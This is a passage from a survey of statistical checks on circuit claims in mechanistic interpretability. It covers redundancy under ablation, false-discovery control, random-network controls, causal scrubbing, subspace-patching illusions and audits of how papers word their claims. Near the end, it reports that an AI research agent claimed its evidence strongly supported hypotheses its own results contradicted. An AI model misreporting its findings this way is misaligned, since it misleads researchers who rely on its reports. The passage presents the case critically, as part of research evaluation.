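$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B.$$

Setting either $A$ or $B$ alone to zero doesn't change the output, because the other node still carries the input. A test that removes one node at a time would therefore classify both as unnecessary, even though the output is always 0 when both are removed.

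The backup name movers in the IOI circuit distort the results of removing one component at a time. Removing one backup hardly changes the score while the ordinary name movers still work. Removing an ordinary name mover lowers the score by less than that head usually contributes, because the backups compensate. The same name mover would look much more important in a circuit without the backups. The measured importance of an edge therefore depends on what else the circuit contains.

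Wang and colleagues' criterion can reveal a backup head because it first removes other heads. But each of the 26 heads has about 34 million possible sets of other heads, and if researchers try enough of them, noise alone may produce a large change for some set. A fair reference distribution would come from testing random heads with the same number of sets. Researchers can instead remove edges one at a time and remeasure the rest after each removal. In the example above, this would keep one of the two nodes, and the order of removal would determine which one.

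Another option is to set a component to a different value instead of removing it. Setting $A$ to 1 in the example makes the output 1 regardless of the input. A circuit that leaves out $A$ would still predict 0 when $X$ is 0, and this error shows that $A$ can affect the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that in larger networks nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways.

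Good performance after an ablation does not prove that a backup component changed its behaviour to compensate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed 15 sparse-autoencoder features that respond to particular names in GPT-2's layer 9, and infers that the model has redundant pathways because it still answered 98% of IOI prompts correctly. But the average logit difference was 3.71 before any ablation, so it could have fallen a long way before the wrong name came out ahead. The 15 features may also have held only part of the layer's information about the names.

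### False-discovery control

The Bonferroni correction protects against even one false positive, which makes it hard to find anything among hundreds or thousands of candidates. Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the candidates they accept. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

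$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k\alpha}{m},$$

and accepts the first $k$ candidates. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applied one such correction across 208 tests of layers in several models. With a 5% limit, Bonferroni would require a p-value of 0.00024 for each layer. If 100 layers passed under Benjamini–Hochberg, the hundredth p-value could be as high as 0.024.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) combines FDR control with tests that allow repeated checks. The null hypothesis for each feature is that it is not causally necessary, and paired ablations test this. As in the betting intervals for faithfulness scores, a gambler bets against the null hypothesis, and the e-value is the gambler's money after each round. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected e-value is at most 1, so a large e-value is evidence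 that the feature is causally necessary.

To choose among the features, Khera uses the e-BH procedure, which sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and accepts the first $k$ for the largest $k$ with

$$e_{(k)} \geq \frac{m}{k\alpha}.$$

With 89 candidates and a 5% limit, a single feature would need an e-value of 1,780 to pass alone. Six features could pass together if each had an e-value of at least 297. The guarantee holds even if the features' results depend on one another in any way and researchers stop collecting data whenever they like. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a sample size chosen without looking at the results, as well as assumptions about dependence.

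On synthetic data with a known answer, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in 10 runs. It was more likely to find features with larger causal effects, so it can miss weak ones. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it accepted 6 of 89 candidate features, and five of these had published interpretations that fit the task.

A competing method, model-X knockoffs, found none on the same data. It gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same statistical relations to the other features but no further information about the label. A real feature has to predict the label better than its copy. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) used this method to keep 129 of 512 candidates with a false discovery rate (FDR) limit of 10%, so up to about 13 of the 129 would be expected to be false.

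The difference between six features and none does not by itself show that the sequential test is more sensitive. Knockoffs test whether a feature carries information about the label, while Khera's ablations test whether the model needs the feature. Also, at a 5% limit, the usual version of knockoffs with an exact FDR guarantee selects either no features or at least 20, so it would return none if only six stood out, however clear their effects were.

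Researchers could apply the sequential method to a circuit's edges. With an FDR limit of 5%, no more than 5% of the certified edges would be unneeded on average. This is a more realistic claim than perfect minimality for a circuit with hundreds of edges. But researchers would still miss backup components if they ablated only one edge at a time.

### Random-network controls

Comparing a circuit with random circuits from the same trained network tests the circuit, but not the method that found it. The method might produce a convincing circuit from any network, including one that has learned nothing. Researchers can check for this by running the entire analysis on networks with random weights.

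*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper uses "dead salmon" to mean an explanation that an interpretability method finds in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It lists circuit discovery among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

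The proposed test starts with a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a circuit's faithfulness. Researchers run the method on the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$, then run it again on $B$ randomised networks with the same architecture. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator prevents a p-value of zero and keeps the false-positive rate within its limit for any $B$. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. Because the test reruns the search on every network, it accounts for good-looking results that the search finds by chance, which the tests of Shi and colleagues do not.

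*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to probes of the language model BERT. Probes of every layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing did, but none did significantly better than probes of the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes of the middle layers did significantly better than those of the random copies. Random layers preserve much of the information already present in the words, so a probe can beat guessing without using anything the model learned in training.

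A third experiment, on place names in Pythia-160m, randomised the transformer blocks but kept the trained embeddings. A probe of the embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and a probe of the random blocks' output still explained about 38%. Probes of the trained model's final layers explained significantly more than this, which suggests that the model adds some spatial information to what the embeddings contain.

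Extending this to circuits is harder because a randomly initialised network cannot do the task. Its logit difference on IOI will be close to zero, and so will that of almost any circuit inside it. If the statistic is the absolute gap between circuit and model, the random network's circuits will look almost perfectly faithful. If it is a percentage of the model's logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and the result means little. If it is the amount of logit difference the circuit recovers, a circuit from a trained network will pass easily, but mainly because only the trained network can do IOI.

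Less drastic randomisation may give a better comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests reinitialising only some blocks, using partly trained versions of the model, or shuffling the labels. These controls test different things, so researchers should report which one they used. The label exchanges in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* are a form of label shuffling.

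Studies sometimes use similar words for a different check. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* uses "random initializations" to mean three random seeds and different discovery samples, all applied to trained networks. The resulting circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0, which is evidence only that the search is stable.

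## Can a circuit pass every check and still be the wrong explanation?

A circuit could match its model closely, beat every random circuit, contain no unnecessary edges and come back each time researchers repeat the search. They could still be wrong about how the model performs the task, because a circuit claim usually combines three claims:

- These edges are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on the tested prompts.
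- No other set of edges would do equally well.
- The edges compute what the researchers say they compute, for example whether a name has occurred before.

Faithfulness scores, confidence intervals and equivalence tests mainly help assess whether a circuit's edges are enough to reproduce the model's behavior. Minimality tests check for unneeded parts, but even if they find none, there can still be a competing circuit. None of these tests depends on how the circuit's parts are interpreted. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels of the duplicate token heads and the name movers, the faithfulness of the IOI circuit would still have been 87%.

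### Many perfect circuits in one network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. In the model $y = (a + b)x$, data can show that $a + b$ is 5, but no amount of data can show whether $a$ is 2 or 3. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria for circuits determine a single explanation in this sense. They used networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

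Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

They then worked out which logic gates each circuit might contain. A neuron's activation is a continuous number, so someone has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.3 and an AND gate if it is 0.7. Méloux and colleagues accepted any labelling that stayed consistent from one layer to the next. Each of the 85 circuits had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six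 hidden neurons.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not single out one explanation. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking whether the inputs are (0,1) or (1,0). Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by replacing the activations that supposedly held an intermediate result with those from another input. They then checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers could match them to the network in 159 ways.

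As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, counting only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

This problem differs from the instability of circuits found on different samples, which more prompts may reduce. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise that the researchers added. All 85 circuits give the right output for all four, so more data cannot help researchers choose between them.

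These experiments used a lenient criterion. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers, even if its raw output differed from the network's. Some of the 85 circuits may also be larger versions of others. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. The largest network Méloux and colleagues studied distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and its small final part has 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. They accept that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

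They also discuss the pragmatic reply that several valid explanations may be acceptable if all of them predict and control the model's behaviour. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. However, two circuits that match on the tested prompts may not be equally useful for control. If either circuit can do the task alone, cutting one leaves the behaviour intact, so anyone who wants to remove it has to find both. The pragmatic reply is convincing only if researchers have also compared the circuits on new prompts and under interventions.

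### Causal scrubbing

Testing an interpretation requires an experiment whose result depends on it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes one. Researchers write their hypothesis as a small graph showing which parts of the model matter and what each represents. They then replace activations in every way that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right. If a part supposedly doesn't matter, its activation can come from any input. If it supposedly represents a certain feature, its activation can come from any input with the same value of that feature. Causal scrubbing therefore also replaces activations inside the circuit, which an ordinary faithfulness test leaves in place apart from the effects of ablating the rest of the model.

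Take a model that reads two digits from 0 to 9 and answers "yes" if at least one of them is above 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first digit, part B checks the second, and part D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Scrubbing the model on the input (5, 2) works like this:

1. Note the correct answer for (5, 2), which is "yes".
2. D supposedly represents only the answer, so pick another input with the same answer, such as (1, 8).
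3. For (1, 8), A's check fails and B's succeeds. Take A's activation from any input whose first digit is 3 or less, such as (2, 6), and B's from any input whose second digit is above 3, such as (0, 4).
4. Run D on these two activations and compare its output with the answer from step 1.

If the hypothesis is true, D still answers "yes", and the scrubbed model is right on every input.

Now suppose the researcher claims that only the first digit matters. B's activation can then come from any input. If the first digit is above 3, which happens 60% of the time, the answer is still right. Otherwise the answer depends on B, and a random B gives the right answer 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Overall accuracy falls from 100% to 81%. But 84% of inputs have the answer "yes", so even shuffling the model's answers among the inputs would give 73%. On a scale where shuffling scores 0% and the intact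 model scores 100%, the false hypothesis scores only 29%. Redwood Research used the same kind of scale, but with the model's loss instead of accuracy.

The method exposed gaps in Redwood Research's own hypotheses. One hypothesis described what three heads check in a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. It recovered 84% to 88% of performance when it also specified how some of the heads get their information, and 72% when it specified this for all three. A simple account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, recovered 35% in a two-layer model, and a more elaborate one recovered 86%.

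Such a percentage is hard to interpret. One of the method's authors later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret it. To this author, 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but a lower figure could mean either that it lacked minor details or that it was too incomplete to be useful.

Causal scrubbing can also take a lot of compute, because it treats every path through the hypothesis separately. A hypothesis with ten layers of two nodes, each connected to both nodes in the next layer, has 1,024 paths. In the worst case, the compute required grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Each swap also requires another input with exactly the same value of the feature, which the dataset may not contain.

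### How a false hypothesis can pass

A true hypothesis predicts that the swaps will leave the average performance unchanged, but a false one can make the same prediction and be right. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) demonstrates this on small graphs whose workings are known. In one example, a model should add up several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but it adds 2 too many. Its error is therefore always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number at random, with these results:

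| Swap | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis appears to recover 100% of performance. Random labels would give an average error of 6, so the model was doing much better than chance. Changes in error are more likely to cancel out when the model performs badly, because the swaps can then improve some answers as well as worsen others. Looking at individual inputs would reveal these changes.

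Other failures come from hypotheses that are too vague. The claim that part of a model sorts a list passes no matter which sorting method the model uses, because all sorting methods give the same output. A reader who has one method in mind may take the result as evidence for that method.

Causal scrubbing also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. In IOI sentences, the repeated name is always the last one mentioned, so testing on those sentences alone could not distinguish a head that responds to repetition from one that responds to the most recent name.

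Redwood Research adds that a hypothesis can pass because it omits something that hurts performance. If it leaves out the negative name movers, scrubbing may remove their influence and make the remaining parts look more effective than they are. Redwood suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the scrubbed result most. Without such a check, failing the test is strong evidence against a hypothesis, but passing is weaker evidence for it.

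### Patching a single direction

Some interpretations concern only part of what a component carries. An activation is a vector, and researchers often think that a feature corresponds to one direction in it. To test this, they run the model on prompt $B$ but set the activation's value along a direction $v$ to its value on prompt $A$:

$$\text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two activations' projections on the unit vector $v$. If the model now behaves as if the feature had changed, they may conclude that $v$ represents it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent, choosing the one that changes the output in the desired way.

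Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal. $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what the network outputs for $x = 5$. The patch works because the variation in $h_1$ activates a dormant pathway through $h_2$, even though the network never uses this direction to carry its input.

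Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names in an IOI sentence comes first. They searched in an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes little to the IOI circuit, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the other name scores higher on average.

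| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the MLP layer's direction is the part that the layer's output weights cancel, so patching it alone had no effect. Patching the comparable part in the residual stream had a small effect (13.9%). If the rest of the direction carried the information, removing the disconnected part should make little difference. This was true in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the direction is genuine, but not in the MLP layer.

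In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the illusions seen in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, where rotating the axes turns the "illusory" direction into the genuine one. They think this defence is less plausible in a transformer, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also point out that a direction found by DAS still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether an explanation must describe the mechanism or only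 be useful.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching one part of an activation can change the output more than patching all of it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the three-unit network, where the sum is exact, patching $h_3$ raises the output by 4, and so does patching the illusory direction. Patching the remaining direction lowers it by 4, so patching everything raises it by 4. If the percentages for the MLP layer also add up roughly, patching the rest of that layer has an effect of about −55%.

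Tanyel and Ayvaz also trace much of the excess to DAS's training objective, which usually rewards ever larger effects. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the learned effect came close to that target across fourteen models. This supports the reply's claim that training matters, but also the original warning that a large effect does not show where a model stores information. Patching the whole activation at the same place requires no training, so researchers can use it as a baseline for judging a learned direction.

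### Other prompts

A faithfulness test on templated prompts supports a claim only about those prompts. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes that two algorithms can agree on every test input and behave very differently on other inputs, so agreement on the templates doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

Circuits sometimes fail after fairly small changes to the task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the entity-binding circuit for one variant of the task was far less faithful on the other variant. The circuits in the protein model ESM-3, however, withstood a change in the type of corrupted sequence. Researchers therefore have to test each kind of change they want the claim to cover.

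### Other models and training runs

A circuit found in one model may not exist in another that performs the same task. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare models without spelling out their algorithms. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's. If two models work the same way, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants, and the resulting score, congruity, should be near 1. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

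Sun and Toneva first tried the method on 600 small transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They built the models to follow six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

Average congruity on IOI was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence about how Pythia does the task. Sun and Toneva suggest that interpreting Pythia-160M could be enough to understand Pythia-2.8B on IOI. But their method uses published circuits to decide which components to alter, so an error in those circuits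 could affect the comparison. Sun and Toneva also could not explain why two of the pairs from different families had unexpectedly high congruity.

Models with the same architecture and training data can still differ if they were trained from different random seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 8.10 to do the same job in another training run. A claim could still carry over if, for example, heads with the same function appear at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training or connect to similar heads.

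Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged at about the same time in every seed, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. Across all seeds and sizes, a curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how much the strongest head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing, especially between models of different sizes.

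Previous-token heads are a favourable case because they are simple and useful for almost any text. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not the effect of removing them. The results show that this attention pattern recurs across training runs, but not that the heads have the same effect on the output or belong to the same circuits.

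## Which of these practices have researchers adopted?

Researchers who propose a check usually run it in their own papers, so only its use by others is evidence of adoption. The table lists circuit studies from 2025 and 2026 that used a practice introduced by other researchers. These studies are not a random sample, so the table does not show how common each practice is.

| Practice | Studies that ran some version of it |
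|---|---|
| Several ablations | Li and Subramani; *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*; *Function Induction and Task Generalization*; *Conditional Co-Ablation*; *Circuit Condensation*; Mahale |
| Curves over circuit size | Arora and colleagues; Vaidyanathan and colleagues; *RelP*; *Query Circuits*; *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* |
| Sampling error of a circuit's score | *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* |
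| Stability of the search | Bayat Makou and colleagues; *Circuit Condensation*; *CircuitSteer*; *Seeing Through Circuits*; *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* |
| Random baselines | Bayat Makou and colleagues; *Circuit Condensation*; *MechRL* |
| Equivalence, independence and minimality tests of Shi and colleagues | No clear example |

Many of these studies ran less thorough checks than those proposed. Three of the six in the first row varied the ablation only when knocking out selected components, not when running a circuit on its own. To check stability, *CircuitSteer* compared circuits from two samples and the animacy study used three seeds, whereas Méloux and colleagues had drawn 100 bootstrap datasets. Only Mahale varied the ablation together with the metric, the prompts and the search method.

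### Running a check and citing it

*Circuit Condensation* is one of the more thorough examples. It trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then tests the resulting circuits in several ways. On the IOI task, as well as testing a list of edges, it tested Wang and colleagues' hypothesis about what signal the S-inhibition heads carry by swapping that signal between prompts. The answer flipped as predicted in 93% of pairs, compared with 64.5% in the unmodified model. It flipped in 3% of pairs with a random set of edges of the same size, and in none with a deliberately false hypothesis.

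The same study checked for unnecessary edges. In circuits with at most eight edges, cutting any single edge lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. In the largest docstring circuit, no single cut lowered accuracy that much. Cutting edges one at a time can't rule out a smaller combination that works just as well, so the study tried every subset of edges in 19 of its smallest circuits, 5,952 subsets in all. This is only possible for tiny circuits, because a circuit with 12 edges has 4,096 subsets and one with 100 edges has about $10^{30}$.

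Papers that cite the tests of Shi and colleagues are easier to find than papers that report results from them. Hadad and colleagues cite the paper when they argue that minimality is an important guarantee, but they use other definitions of it. The weakest, quasi-minimality, requires only that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. A stronger definition requires this of every component, and the strongest, cardinal minimality, requires that no smaller circuit be faithful. None of these definitions involves comparing an edge with random edges, as Shi and colleagues do.

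Sometimes a name spreads without the procedure behind it. Bayat Makou and colleagues report four metrics, which they call standard and credit to Wang and colleagues. One of them is "minimality", defined as

$$\frac{|C|}{|E|},$$

the number of edges in the circuit divided by the number in the model. Wang and colleagues had instead asked whether each head makes a difference to the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges does well on the ratio even if half of those edges are useless. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran significance tests, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of tests. These are general-purpose tests that compare groups of results or look for trends across them. They do not test whether a circuit is equivalent to its model.

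### The shared task

Faithfulness curves had an advantage over the other practices because a public leaderboard, the circuit track of MIB, requires the data for them. Researchers must submit either circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, or importance scores from which the organisers can build circuits of those sizes. Every entry therefore yields a curve, even if the researchers wouldn't have chosen to report one.

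*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on this leaderboard. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov, were also members of one team, so only two teams were fully independent of the organisers. Participation was small, but several later papers on discovery methods also report MIB's measures.

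No team submitted circuits for all eleven combinations of model and task in the results, counting addition and subtraction together. One team covered nine and the other two covered three each. Arad and colleagues caution that the gaps don't necessarily reflect how much computation the methods require, since teams may have run out of memory or had little access to GPUs before the deadline.

The competition tested every method on the same prompts and counterfactuals, and its CMD results (where lower is better) include a random baseline. But all the results come from a single type of ablation, and the tables contain no confidence intervals. One team used a bootstrap, but only in its search method. The competition did not measure whether any method would find the same circuit again.

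Confidence intervals would have mattered for some of the comparisons. The private test set has 1,000 examples for IOI but only 50 for the multiple-choice questions. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, the 95% interval for their mean over 50 questions is about ±0.11. On multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, the best CMD was 0.04 and the next best 0.05, while the best CPR was 1.19 and the next best 1.16 (higher CPR is better). Paired differences might be much more precise, but readers cannot compute them without the scores for each question.

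Some results in Arad and colleagues' table contradict their statement that all submissions did better than the strongest baselines or about as well. The team that submitted the most circuits had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where the simplest method, EAP, had 0.09. Another method scored 0.57 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, closer to the random baseline's 0.72 than to a standard method's 0.01. The ensemble team reported first place on both CPR and CMD, but Arad and colleagues see no clear winner and think the best method depends on the metric.

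### Two audits of causal claims

Two papers from 2026 have looked at how researchers justify and word their claims about model internals. Both cover more than circuits.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a paper's evidence would support its causal claim. For a circuit found by patching, one such condition is that patching does not activate a normally dormant pathway. Patching did activate one in the three-unit example by Makelov and colleagues.

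One coder examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None had what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more came close.

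Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and do not present the results as estimates for the whole field. Some of their coding is also open to dispute. They list the paper by Wang and colleagues as having no falsifiability test, and name circuit completeness as one of its unstated assumptions. But Wang and colleagues tested completeness and reported that their circuit failed the hardest check. This served as a test of an identification assumption, although the paper did not call it one.

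Two coders carried out a second audit of 30 papers, using only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. They too found no section on identification assumptions, but they could not have found one without the main texts. This result therefore adds almost nothing to the audit of ten papers, where the coder did search the main texts.

By a strict rule, 19 papers treated a validation score as causal support, and by a permissive rule, 26 did. The coders agreed moderately on this question (Cohen's kappa of 0.43). They agreed less on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa of 0.26), mainly because they differed over whether informal remarks on limitations should count. Lin and Liu take this disagreement as a further argument for stating assumptions explicitly.

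Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording of claims with the evidence for them. They used a three-step scale from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation:

| Level | Question | Typical method | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go together with B? | Probing | "predicts", "correlates with" |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Ablation, patching | "mediates", "causally affects" |
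| Counterfactual | For this input, would B have been different if A had been? | Causal scrubbing | "encodes", "computes", "*the* circuit" |

A claim has a gap if it is worded at a higher level than its method supports. Of 185 claims in 50 papers, 53.5% had a gap (95% interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these claims were one level too high, typically because they described a patching result as "the circuit" for a task. The 16 papers on circuit discovery had the highest average gap rate of any group, at 64%.

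This rate measures how claims are worded, and Joshi and colleagues stress that a gap does not make a finding unreliable. They also stress that many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean "can be decoded from". They coded hedged claims such as "may encode" as if they were unhedged. When they excluded gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%.

The figures also depend on the annotator. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and classified the claims under human oversight. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. Seven models then classified all the claims again. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha (another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement), below the study's preset threshold of 0.6. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked from a fixed prompt instead of an interactive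 session, it found gaps in only 41.9% of claims, which is below the 47% to 54% that Joshi and colleagues describe as the robust range.

### How often papers report error bars

Neither audit counted confidence intervals or hypothesis tests. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) counted them for a small sample in *The Story is Not the Science*, while testing MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reviews interpretability research by running the research code. The system fills in a yes-or-no checklist, and one item is whether the main results come with error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, and whether the paper explains what variation they capture.

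Six of ten research projects by people passed this item, and none of twenty projects by an AI research agent did. Even if the ten had been a random sample, which they weren't, the 95% interval for the share that pass would run from 26% to 88%. The ten also cover a broad range of subjects, including a chess network and the editing of facts in language models, so they are weak evidence about circuit papers in particular. A project could pass with error bars over prompts, seeds or anything else, so a pass doesn't show that the researchers checked the stability of a search.

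In some projects, the agent ran the right check but ignored the result. When it tried to replicate the IOI circuit, it concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In a project on how models handle unanswerable questions, the agent found that removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, but still claimed that the circuit was important.

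### What large developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published circuit work with scores of their own design. Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) trace how interpretable features contribute to a model's answer on a single prompt. Two scores measure how little a graph relies on error nodes, which represent what the features miss. The replacement score is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that run through features instead of error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens, weighted by how much each node influences the output.

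This completeness score is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. A graph could score well on both of Anthropic's measures and still give a wrong picture of an ablation's effects. Checking those effects requires separate experiments on the model itself.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports circuit size at a fixed loss. Researchers prune a model until what is left only just reaches a set level of performance on a task, then count the remaining parts. On a faithfulness curve, this means fixing performance and finding the corresponding circuit size, which makes sizes comparable between models. But it gives only one point on the curve, measured under mean ablation, so a different target loss or ablation could change which model appears to have the smaller circuits.

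### Proposals for shared standards

Lin and Liu want conferences to add a disclosure norm to their submission checklists. It has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to support a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what finding would count against it.
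5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the IOI circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Many of the checks described so far, such as a second ablation, could go in the fourth part. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill such sections with boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones.

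Joshi and colleagues offer a one-page checklist on which authors state what they measured, which alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied (such as templates, seeds or ablations) and how far the claim extends. Its central item is whether the method is at least as strong as the claim. On this point the checklist conflicts with the audit in the same paper, which classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, because the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only evidence of association. An author who wrote that a probe shows what a model encodes would pass the checklist but have a two-level gap between method and claim in the audit.

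Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a more statistical checklist called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before they generate the test data, and test it on models they have not yet examined. They then intervene on the mechanism at different strengths, with proper controls. Finally, without retuning any settings, they test whether the claim holds under new conditions. Bugaud also uses power analysis to calculate the sample size each stage needs.

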